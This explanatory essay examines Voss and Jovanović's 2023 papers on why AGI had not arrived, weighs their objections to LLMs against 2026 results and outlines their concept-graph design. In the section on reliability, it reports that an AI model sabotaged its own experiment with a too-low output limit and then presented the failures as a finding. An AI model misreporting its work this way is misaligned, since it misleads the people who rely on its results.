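# Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović's 2023 papers on why AGI had not arrived

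## What are the two papers, and who wrote them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could learn and perform any cognitive task about as well as a human. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now say it is their goal. In August and September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the entrepreneur Peter Voss and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović posted two short papers on why nobody had yet built AGI and how it might be done. In the first, *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, they blame the field's reliance on statistical methods and a shortage of money and people for work aimed directly at AGI. In the second, *Concepts is All You Need*, they propose instead a program that stores what it learns as a web of concepts, and they present Voss's own product, Aigo, as the place to start.

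### The authors and their interest in the matter

Voss came to AI from business. He told Intel's podcast InTechnology in March 2024 that he began as an electronics engineer and founded a company that turned to software, grew from a garage to 400 people and went public. He left thinking that software, including his own, was "quite dumb", and spent five years studying intelligence. During that time he helped develop a test of cognitive ability for South Africa that would not favour people with a Western background. Voss computerised the test, and he says he learned from the work that metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking, predicts general intelligence better than any other trait. The 2023 design includes metacognition. According to a Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Peter Voss*, he ran a company called Adaptive A.I. from 2002 and launched another, Smart Action, in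 2008 to sell Adaptive A.I.'s technology. By 2023 he was writing as the founder of Aigo.ai in Austin, Texas. Jovanović is at Singidunum University in Belgrade, and the second paper lists no company post for him.

Voss said on InTechnology that Aigo.ai has two divisions. One works towards AGI, and the other sells what he calls "a chatbot with a brain" to large call centres. He named the retailer 1-800-Flowers as one of its big customers. The second paper covers both kinds of work. In it, Voss and Jovanović trace Aigo through 20 years of prototypes and commercial versions, then lay out a roadmap from the current system to full AGI. The footnotes link to the company's demonstration videos and to its write-up of a test in which Aigo beat two leading chatbots. The paper lists Voss's affiliation under the title but has no separate statement of competing interests. This doesn't make the argument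 wrong, but the paper also promotes a product that Voss sells, and its performance figures come from people with a stake in the results.

Voss and Jovanović posted the first paper on the preprint server arXiv on 7 August 2023 and had posted a fourth version by 19 September. The second paper appeared on 4 September, days after the company ran the chatbot test at the end of August. Authors can post on arXiv without peer review, and no reviewed version of either paper appears to exist, since Voss and Jovanović name no journal or conference in the second and cite the first as a preprint. In the second paper, they rely on the first for their account of what an AGI should be able to do, and they say they are preparing a further text on benchmarks for early AGI systems.

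### An old ambition and a new name

Voss and Jovanović see AGI as a return to the goal of AI's founders, which they say was to build thinking machines. In their account, most of the founders' successors settled for "narrow" AI, programs that each solve one kind of problem. On InTechnology, Voss gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. He said that its engineers supplied the intelligence and that the machine could not even play checkers.

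The first paper includes a claim that John McCarthy, one of those founders, expected thinking machines within months. On the podcast, Voss put the founders' estimate at "a year or two". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) expected much less in the founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying how machines might use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems.

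McCarthy and colleagues were still optimistic. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, more than the speed and memory of computers. Herbert Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and so did Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, who said in 1967 that the problem would be largely solved within a generation. So Voss and Jovanović are right that the pioneers underestimated the task, but the proposal does not support "within months".

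Their history of the name "AGI" also needs some correction. In the first paper they date the term to 2002 and credit it to Voss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Voss told InTechnology that the three chose it together as the title of a book, which came out in 2005. But in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Goertzel writes that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the collection under the working title "Real AI", that he emailed friends for something less controversial, and that Legg came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". He does not mention Voss. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was less sure, saying that either Legg or Voss suggested the term in an email discussion and that perhaps both men think they invented it. He recalled that they chose it partly because psychologists already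 spoke of a "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure.

The phrase was by then at least eight years old. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off a new arms race. Goertzel learned of this only after his book was published, and he acknowledges it in both of his accounts. The evidence indicates that Voss took part in the discussion that gave the book its title and the field its name, but Legg has a better claim to having suggested the phrase, and Gubrud's paper contains its first known use.

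### What the authors mean by their terms

In the second paper, Voss and Jovanović define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive task, "especially novel ones", at a level comparable to a human. They write that the ability to acquire knowledge matters much more in designing an AGI than having knowledge. Voss makes the same point using the example of children, who know very little but can learn almost anything.

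Other people use the term more loosely. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system that knew a great deal but could not keep learning, for example, could satisfy Huang and still fail the standard of the 2023 papers.

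Voss and Jovanović use "statistical AI" to mean programs that learn patterns from large collections of data. They are most concerned with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers inside the network, which are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Voss explained this on InTechnology using the name GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". The model is generative because it produces text. It is pre-trained because its learning happens beforehand, "at the factory", which he said costs $400 million or more, and he described the model as "read-only" after that. The transformer is the network design that nearly all LLMs share.

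New information can still reach such a model through its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, which works as a short-term memory. In the August 2023 test that Voss and Jovanović report, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Anthropic's Claude 2 had one of 100,000. A model can also look things up in an outside database. The weights don't change in either case, and Voss considers this one of the main reasons to think that LLMs cannot become AGI.

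Voss and Jovanović instead favor what they call "Cognitive AI", systems whose designers begin from the requirements of human-like thought, such as learning continuously, forming concepts and taking context into account. Most such systems are cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind that specify how memory, learning, reasoning and control work together. The idea is much older than the two papers. The AI pioneer Allen Newell and his students began work on Soar, a well-known example, in the 1980s.

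### DARPA's three waves

To place Cognitive AI in the history of the field, the authors borrow a scheme from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. John Launchbury, who then directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, set it out in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He divided AI into three waves, and Voss and Jovanović adopted them with changes:

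| Wave | Launchbury | Voss and Jovanović |
|---|---|---|
| First | Handcrafted knowledge: experts write rules, as in chess programs and the tax software TurboTax | Rules and handcrafted knowledge: expert systems, Deep Blue |
| Second | Statistical learning: voice and face recognition | Statistical learning: the game-playing program AlphaZero, ChatGPT |
| Third | Contextual adaptation: systems that build models to explain what they perceive | Cognitive AI and autonomous contextual adaptation: cognitive architectures |

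Launchbury illustrated the third wave with two examples. The only explanation a second-wave image classifier can give for labeling a picture "cat" is that "cat" had the highest calculated probability, whereas a third-wave system would point to the ears, the paws and the fur. In his second example, a statistical system might need 50,000 or 100,000 samples to learn to read handwritten digits, but a program with a model of how the hand moves across the page could learn a new character from one or two.

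Voss and Jovanović want much of this too, including systems that learn from single examples, adapt to context and carry knowledge from one level of abstraction to another. But Launchbury never mentions cognitive architectures or AGI, and he opens by dismissing talk of machines overtaking humanity as "hype and bluster". He also thought the way forward was to combine the first two waves, whereas Voss and Jovanović insist that Cognitive AI is not "just a mashup" of them, though they allow that it borrows from both. On InTechnology, Voss went further and said that the third wave, "according to DARPA", starts with understanding what cognition requires. That is a fair summary of his own programme, but it isn't what Launchbury wrote.

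DARPA's other statements do not equate its third wave with Cognitive AI. Arati Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited*, slides from her time as the agency's director, uses the same three labels and ends on contextual adaptation. When DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for its AI Next campaign, it complained that second-wave systems need large amounts of good training data, do not adapt to changing conditions and cannot explain their results. All three complaints recur in the case for Cognitive AI. However, the research areas DARPA listed were of a different kind, such as reliability, security, explainability and common sense, and it named no cognitive architecture. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page describes the third wave as systems that acquire knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models", which specifies what they should do but leaves their design fairly open. More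 recently, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) connected the three-wave scheme with DARPA's work on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. That is nearer to Launchbury's union of the two waves than to a mind designed from scratch.

DARPA shares much of Voss and Jovanović's diagnosis, but they add the step from "contextual adaptation" to "cognitive architectures". That step needs its own argument, because a reader who accepts that a third wave is coming could expect it to grow out of LLMs or some hybrid.

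### What they hope AGI will bring

Voss and Jovanović find the neglect of AGI surprising because they expect so much from it. Their most vivid example in the first paper is a million artificial researchers working on cancer. The appeal is that anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a trained program, whereas every human scientist has to go through the same long training.

Voss said on InTechnology that he expects "radical abundance", in which AI cuts the cost of goods and services so far that people can live in luxury with little or no work, as if everybody had won the lottery. He knows that lottery winners often cope badly, and hopes that AGI will help people cope. Everyone would have a personal assistant that serves its owner's interests rather than a large corporation's, and it could also act as a psychologist. He thinks the assistant could run on something like a smartphone,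 since the systems his company was building in 2024 would run on a five-year-old laptop.

Neither paper discusses loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or other catastrophic risks. When asked about threats on the podcast, Voss said that he was "not really that concerned about risk from AI directly". He thinks many of the problems with present AI arise because it is not intelligent enough, and that more intelligence will make it safer. He gave no argument that a more intelligent system would also share its owners' goals. The cancer example shows why one might want such an argument, since copying a good researcher a million times would also copy any fault in the researcher's aims. Gubrud, by contrast, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 to warn of a war.

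## Why did the authors think the field was on the wrong path, and were they right?

The programmers of a traditional chess program decide how it scores positions and searches through possible moves. The computer then applies their method very fast and may beat the world champion, as Deep Blue did. But if the rules changed so that pawns could move backward, the programmers would have to work out a pawn's new value and rewrite the program. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) call the intelligence behind such a program external, because the ability to solve the problem belongs to the programmers. A program with internal intelligence would learn the changed game by itself. They think AI went wrong when researchers stopped trying to build internal intelligence and used their own intelligence to solve one problem after another.

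The difference is one of degree. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, given only the rules, but DeepMind had to train it from scratch for each new game. LLMs are even harder to place. Voss and Jovanović put "statistical abilities" on the external side, along with hand-written rules, and describe both as fixed and tied to one domain. They are right that LLMs are fixed, since people decide when and on what an LLM trains, but wrong that LLMs are tied to one domain, because a single model can discuss contract law and write software.

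Voss and Jovanović make four technical objections to LLMs in one short paragraph. LLMs make things up because they generate plausible text. Their knowledge is fixed in training. They cannot reason robustly because they learn correlations. And neural networks can lose old skills when they train on new ones. The authors say an AGI must be reliable and predictable, keep learning throughout its life, reason, and direct its own thinking. They conclude that LLMs are "extremely unlikely" to grow into AGI with "relatively minor enhancements", though they allow that carefully checked LLM answers could help teach an AGI general knowledge.

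### Making things up

An LLM builds its answers from likely continuations, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. In 2023, anyone who used ChatGPT for long saw it make false statements. By November 2026, the problem had shrunk enough that Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

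The models look worse in tests made the same month. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of that drop occurs because errors compound, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. But errors also compound in the same way when someone uses a model to automate a long chain of steps.

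The results don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The results also suggest a different cause from the one in the 2023 paper. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting mugs, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and they are not quite the same as inventing facts. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

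The research group Epoch AI tested how reliably models do office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard they apply to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which bears directly on metacognition, one of the abilities that Voss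 and Jovanović say an AGI must have.

Voss and Jovanović were right that reliability would still be a problem three years later. It is less clear that the problem is inherent in the approach. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The 2023 papers also don't specify a maximum error rate for AGI, so the remaining errors alone can't show that the approach won't lead to it.

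### Correlation and reasoning

The claim about reasoning is the boldest of the four. Voss and Jovanović write that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because of their "correlational nature". In the second paper, they explain that an LLM represents words and ideas as vectors, or lists of numbers. It derives these vectors from what occurs together in its training data and helps with prediction, whereas a person would rely on the features of real things. The vectors are also all the same length, whatever they represent. Voss and Jovanović think both properties hinder robust reasoning.

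This objection is much less convincing now than it was in 2023. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

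A defender of the 2023 paper could reply that a proof checker rejects bad steps, so even an erratic reasoner might reach a proof by keeping the steps that pass. That is a fair point about the word "robust", and the coffee mugs support it. But a checker does not come up with the steps, which mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years.

Mathematics also has a vast literature to learn from, and Voss and Jovanović care most about novel tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests those better. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. Ordinary people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026 the best models scored almost nothing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another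 that OpenAI's own software makes possible. In the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand that it had made up.

The two scores differ because of memory. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other setup, its reasoning state carried over from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories. Astra could evidently reason well enough to solve nearly all the games, but it did worse in the standard setup because it lost track of its earlier thinking. That counts against Voss and Jovanović on reasoning, but it fits their view that memory has to be closely tied to the rest of cognition.

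ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world mostly doesn't.

### Fixed knowledge and forgetting

The objection that an LLM stops learning once its training ends has held up much better. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar rules while it played, but only within its context window, and its weights didn't change. It loses what it learned when the context is gone, unless someone has saved it.

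Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, draw the line in a helpful place. A system can take new knowledge into its weights through further training, or it can leave the weights alone and reach the knowledge through searches and tools. Voss, in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, a later essay, accepts that companies do both and argues that neither removes the limitation:

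- Fine-tuning, which means a round of extra training, can shift a model's responses only in a limited way, and too much of it damages other abilities.
- A long context window can confuse the model about which earlier remarks still matter, and the model reprocesses the whole history for every word it produces.
- Web search is useful when good sources exist, but he calls it "essentially just intelligent search".

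He overstates how much computation a long context requires, since companies store the intermediate results for earlier text instead of recomputing them for each new word. But his main point stands. Notes and searches are much better at supplying the kind of knowledge a doctor gets by looking up a dosage than the kind a doctor gains by learning to recognize a rare disease.

Continuing to train a neural network can cause catastrophic forgetting. The network stores all its skills in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can make it worse at an old one. Researchers measure forgetting by subtracting the model's current score on each old task from its best past score, then averaging the differences. For example, if a model's translation accuracy falls from a best of 90% to 70% after legal training, its forgetting on that task is 20 percentage points.

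In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort the partial remedies into four groups. Engineers can mix old training examples in with the new ones, penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, add small new modules and train only those, or restrict the directions in which the weights may move. All of these trade stability against plasticity, because a network that preserves old skills more strictly has less room for new ones.

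The remedies work well enough for companies to use them. Models given extra training in medicine, finance or law often beat the general models they came from on tests in those fields. But Jiang and colleagues describe problems that Voss and Jovanović did not foresee. Repeated updates gradually reduce a model's ability to learn, and when a company moves to a newer general model, it has to rebuild the specialist skills it had added to the old one. Jiang's team examined more than 20 industrial models and found that few developers have a reusable procedure for updating them. LLMs are still a long way from learning a skill one day and keeping it the next. These two objections remain the strongest of the four, and LLM developers broadly agree with them.

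### Have the enhancements been minor?

Much of the progress since 2023 has come from additions to the basic LLM. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked, and they connect models to tools and outside memory. Whether Voss and Jovanović's forecast is failing depends partly on whether these additions count as "relatively minor enhancements".

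Some benchmark gains plainly do come from changes outside the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain in July when the company let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes Astra's result on similar grounds, that the weights were the same and only the software around them differed. But such a change is about as minor as an enhancement can be. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change, though Voss and Jovanović themselves list it under the second wave, as part of statistical AI, so its successes count in favor of the approach they reject.

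The opposite answer is that these additions are major because they supply what a bare LLM lacked. Voss and Jovanović's account of what an AGI needs includes persistent memory, tool use and checking one's own work. On this reading, the industry has been building a cognitive architecture piece by piece around an LLM. This view has some merit, but if every addition that works counts as Cognitive AI, no result could show that the forecast was wrong. In his essay, Voss instead treats the additions as attempts to get around frozen weights and still calls statistical AI a dead end. His position is more testable, and it now depends mainly on continual learning.

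### Had AGI arrived by September 2026?

According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, which the company has long defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Epoch's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has met that definition, at least for the kind of work Epoch does. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mollick asks whether an AI matches most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

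The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and found no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposals range from Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests conversation, to the Nilsson Employment Test, which tests the ability to do human jobs. A recent one by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage sets ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of AGI. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found it, and Astra had formalized and checked the result.

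The announcement was premature by the standard of the 2023 papers. Astra can work out a new game faster than most people, but it does not build one skill on another over months, as a new employee does. Still, a reader who took "extremely unlikely" literally in 2023 would not have expected an LLM to come this close.

### Why so few people were trying

Voss and Jovanović argue that AGI had not arrived because no project had combined the right theory with enough money. They do not think computing power was the main obstacle, since ChatGPT had shown what existing hardware could do.

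Voss and Jovanović begin their longer answer by saying that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of people in AI research work directly on AGI. They count work as direct if it is an identified step in an overall plan to reach AGI, and they say that generative AI research fails this test. But OpenAI and DeepMind would say they do have such a plan, with larger and better-trained models as its steps, so the test excludes them only if the reader already agrees that their plan can't work.

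The complaint about money has a similar weakness. Cognitive architecture projects have run for decades, and Voss and Jovanović concede that none has shown enough commercial promise to attract serious funding. They also blame the designs, which they consider too modular and inefficient, with too little theory about learning. The paper doesn't show whether investors underfunded a good idea or noticed that it wasn't working.

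Voss and Jovanović add that nearly all the leading experts come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic, which makes it "almost impossible" for them to see what cognition requires. They give no figures for this, and there are prominent exceptions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has a first degree in experimental psychology, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

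The argument from incentives is better. Academics need to publish, companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money, and nearly everyone would rather beat an existing benchmark than replace it. As a result, effort goes to problems people already know how to make progress on. Even a team with a sound theory and plenty of money can fall into what Voss and Jovanović call the narrow AI trap. Suppose such a team has a deadline and its system keeps failing one type of question. The quickest fix is for a programmer to work out the answer and write a rule for it. The score goes up, but the programmer supplied the intelligence, and the system is no better at learning. Aigo itself contains rules and hard-coded functions that Voss and Jovanović propose to replace in the second paper.

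The trap describes well how a conversational product fills up with special cases. It fits LLMs less well, since their developers have mostly moved away from hand-written solutions toward general training. But LLM developers can run into a similar problem. Hong and colleagues note that companies sometimes train models to the benchmark, as schools teach to the test. Epoch's later results suggest that this can hide differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on its index of benchmark scores but are 17 points apart on its office tasks.

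### Tests that an early AGI could pass

Voss and Jovanović also object that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing benchmarks, IQ tests and professional entrance exams. This objection protects their own work from criticism, but it is sensible enough, because a bright four-year-old would fail the bar exam and a machine that learns like a child would start out knowing about as little.

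But a system with no potential would fail those exams too. If the theory predicts low scores, they can't count against it, and an investor or fellow researcher needs some other way to tell a promising early system from a poor one. In the second paper, Voss and Jovanović say that tests should fit the theory, senses and curriculum of the system being tested. That makes comparison even harder, since each project would have its own exam. They do recognize the danger that developers will test what their system can do instead of what it should be able to do. They propose that outsiders who understand the theory well design the tests, and they refer readers to their planned text, "Benchmarks for Proto-AGI", for more. The only comparison with LLMs that they report was made by the company itself.

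In 2023 Voss and Jovanović could fairly say that the popular benchmarks rewarded knowledge over learning. By late 2026 outsiders had built at least one prominent benchmark that put learning first, ARC-AGI-3. It requires only very basic ideas that everyone has, and it measures how much experience a player needs before it can solve a new game. A child-like general learner should make some headway on it, however little it has read, though the top score in late 2026 belonged to an LLM.

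## How would a system built on concepts work?

Voss and Jovanović start from what an AGI has to be able to do. Each paper has its own list of requirements, one with twelve items and the other with ten, and the two overlap heavily. Combined, they come to roughly this:

- The system must learn about objects, actions and the relations between them, in a world with three dimensions of space and one of time. Its data may be noisy, incomplete or wrong. It must also connect words to concepts, so that it learns language by understanding it.
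- It must learn piece by piece, in real time, mostly unaided, throughout its life and on limited hardware. It should be able to learn from a single example, by imitation, by trial and error, from instructions and by reading, and to unlearn what turns out to be false.
- It must reason abstractly, plan, work out what other people think, and monitor and direct its own thinking.
- It needs a long-term memory, and a short-term one that lets it interpret each input in light of what came before.
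- It needs attention, some means of selecting what matters from everything it senses.

Few researchers would object to these requirements, since they mostly describe what people do. They are also loose, because neither paper specifies how well the system must do each thing. Voss and Jovanović's second paper adds the distinctive requirement that the system store what it knows as concepts described by measurable features, and most of the design follows from this.

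### A screen, a keyboard and a mouse

Voss and Jovanović call their target the "Helen Hawking" model, after Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, and Stephen Hawking, the physicist who did much of his work while almost completely paralyzed. Because Keller and Hawking both had outstanding minds, Voss and Jovanović reason that an AGI would not need sharp eyes or nimble hands. It could manage with a view of a computer desktop, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard.

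In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) had already cited Keller and Hawking to justify giving his prototype greatly reduced senses and movement. He built it to work in a simulated two-dimensional world, which avoided the time, cost and complexity of robotics. On the Data Engineering Podcast, he added that a desktop can show anything from a simple shape to a live camera feed, so developers can start with crude images and raise the resolution later.

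The argument is stronger for output than for input. Hawking had walked and handled things for two decades before his illness, and Keller learned about the world largely through touch, which a desktop doesn't provide. Voss and Jovanović concede that the lack of direct depth perception may be a limitation. It could be a serious one, because in their theory concepts get their meaning from sensed features.

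### From Rover to animal

Suppose a camera shows a dog crossing a yard. Low-level software, which Voss and Jovanović say can be separate from the rest of the system, picks out the dog as an object and measures features such as its size, the shape of its head and the rhythm of its walk. The system stores these measurements as a vector. When similar measurements turn up again, it recognizes the same individual, Rover. It forms the concept "dog" from what Rover shares with other individuals, and the category "animal" from what dogs share with cats and horses. It handles actions the same way, recording values for the speed, height and frequency of a bouncing ball.

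Voss and Jovanović call these records "vectors with a schema". The schema specifies what each number measures. Here is an illustration with invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Size | Snout length | Barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Bella | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tom, a cat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A simple measure of similarity is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. Rover and Bella differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance between them is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3. The distance between Rover and Tom is √(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.81), or about 1.07. A program that groups near neighbors would put the two dogs together and leave Tom out.

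In the 2002 paper, Voss defines a concept by a range of values on each feature, with fuzzy edges. "Dog" would start as size 0.4 to 0.6, snout 0.5 to 0.7 and barking 0.8 to 0.9. A third animal, with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, is slightly too big, but a fuzzy match accepts it and the range for size stretches to 0.7. "Animal" has to cover Tom as well, so its range for barking is wide enough to exclude almost nothing, and the concept depends on other features, such as moving under its own power. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, whose theory of knowledge Voss lists among his influences, described abstraction in much the same way, as keeping an attribute while leaving out its particular measurements.

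The example is easy because its features were well chosen. If the table had recorded color and distance from the camera, Rover might have been grouped with the cat. Choosing features is a large part of forming a concept, and a programmer who chooses them is supplying intelligence from outside, which Voss and Jovanović want to avoid. Neither paper explains how the system would choose features itself, or how it would compare concepts with different features, such as a dog and a debt. It isn't obvious which sensed features a debt has. Voss maintained in 2002 that abstract thought needs no new basic mechanisms, though he called this point controversial, and he withheld some of his algorithms as proprietary.

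### Do LLMs already have concepts?

Voss and Jovanović grant that LLMs demonstrate the power of vectors. They object that an LLM's vectors reflect co-occurrence or usefulness for prediction, all have the same number of dimensions, and do not change while people use the model. Their own system would have vectors of varying size that adapt as it learns.

The claim that the vectors do not change is only partly right. An LLM's weights stay fixed in use, but its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes text, depend on context. Each word starts as a fixed vector, which the network's layers then adjust to fit the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

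Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these changes in 23 models. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to aspects such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The concepts moved by different amounts and in different directions, but not at random. In the four models with reported correlations, context moved concrete words in more consistent directions than abstract ones, though the correlations were modest (between -0.21 and -0.41). The pattern of movement in one model also helped predict how other words moved in three different models.

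Context can even override what a word meant in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave a model long sequences of familiar words, ordered by random walks on a graph the model had never seen. With enough context, the model's representations of the words suddenly reorganized to match the graph. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new structure appeared but did not replace the old one. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a partial explanation. They proved that, within a transformer block, processing a text with context is equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly altered weights, although the stored weights never change.

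Some evidence also supports Voss and Jovanović. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models often encode a new meaning given in the prompt but then fail to use it, even in simple tasks. The best reasoning models they tested could not use such patterns reliably either. So an LLM's concepts adapt during use, but the adaptation is temporary and the model may be unable to make much use of it.

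The complaint about co-occurrence is harder to assess because "usefulness for prediction" is so broad. Knowing that spiders have eight legs is useful for predicting text, but it is also a fact about spiders. Hu and colleagues found that the models' representations resembled one another much more than they resembled Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors built from co-occurrence. Scrambling the contexts also weakened the resemblance between models. These results count against simple co-occurrence, but models trained on similar text could share a structure that doesn't match the world.

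Another difficulty is that researchers can often detect a concept in a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. A better test is to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several such experiments on Claude. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, though the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude evidently had one representation of the country that it could use for several purposes, which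 is much of what Voss and Jovanović want from a concept.

Anthropic studied its own model, but Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic's method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases in five other models, and changing a concept in those models again changed their answers in the predicted direction.

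The number of dimensions is fixed within a given model, but this is less restrictive than it sounds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, treat each internal state as a sum of vectors for particular concepts. There can be more of these concept vectors than dimensions, because only a few are strongly active at a time. States with the same number of dimensions can combine two concepts or a dozen. Voss and Jovanović cite no experiment in which the fixed number of dimensions harms reasoning.

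Shani's *From Found to Designed* (2026) is the best recent support for Voss and Jovanović's position. Shani agrees that LLMs contain rich concept-like structure but considers it well short of human concepts. Researchers have to extract it after training, and when they retrain a model from a different random start, they find only a fraction of the same features again. Shani concludes that designers should build explicit concepts into LLMs. This view is more favorable to LLMs than Voss's, but Shani's warnings about explicit concepts apply to his approach too. Making a concept explicit, for example as a node in a graph, does not guarantee that it will combine with others by reusable rules, as human concepts do. Fixing concepts too early can also erase distinctions that a system would otherwise have learned.

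### One graph for everything

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and links. For example, a node for Rover might have an "is a" link to "dog" and an "owned by" link to a person. In Voss and Jovanović's design, the nodes also carry feature vectors, and every mental function uses the same graph.

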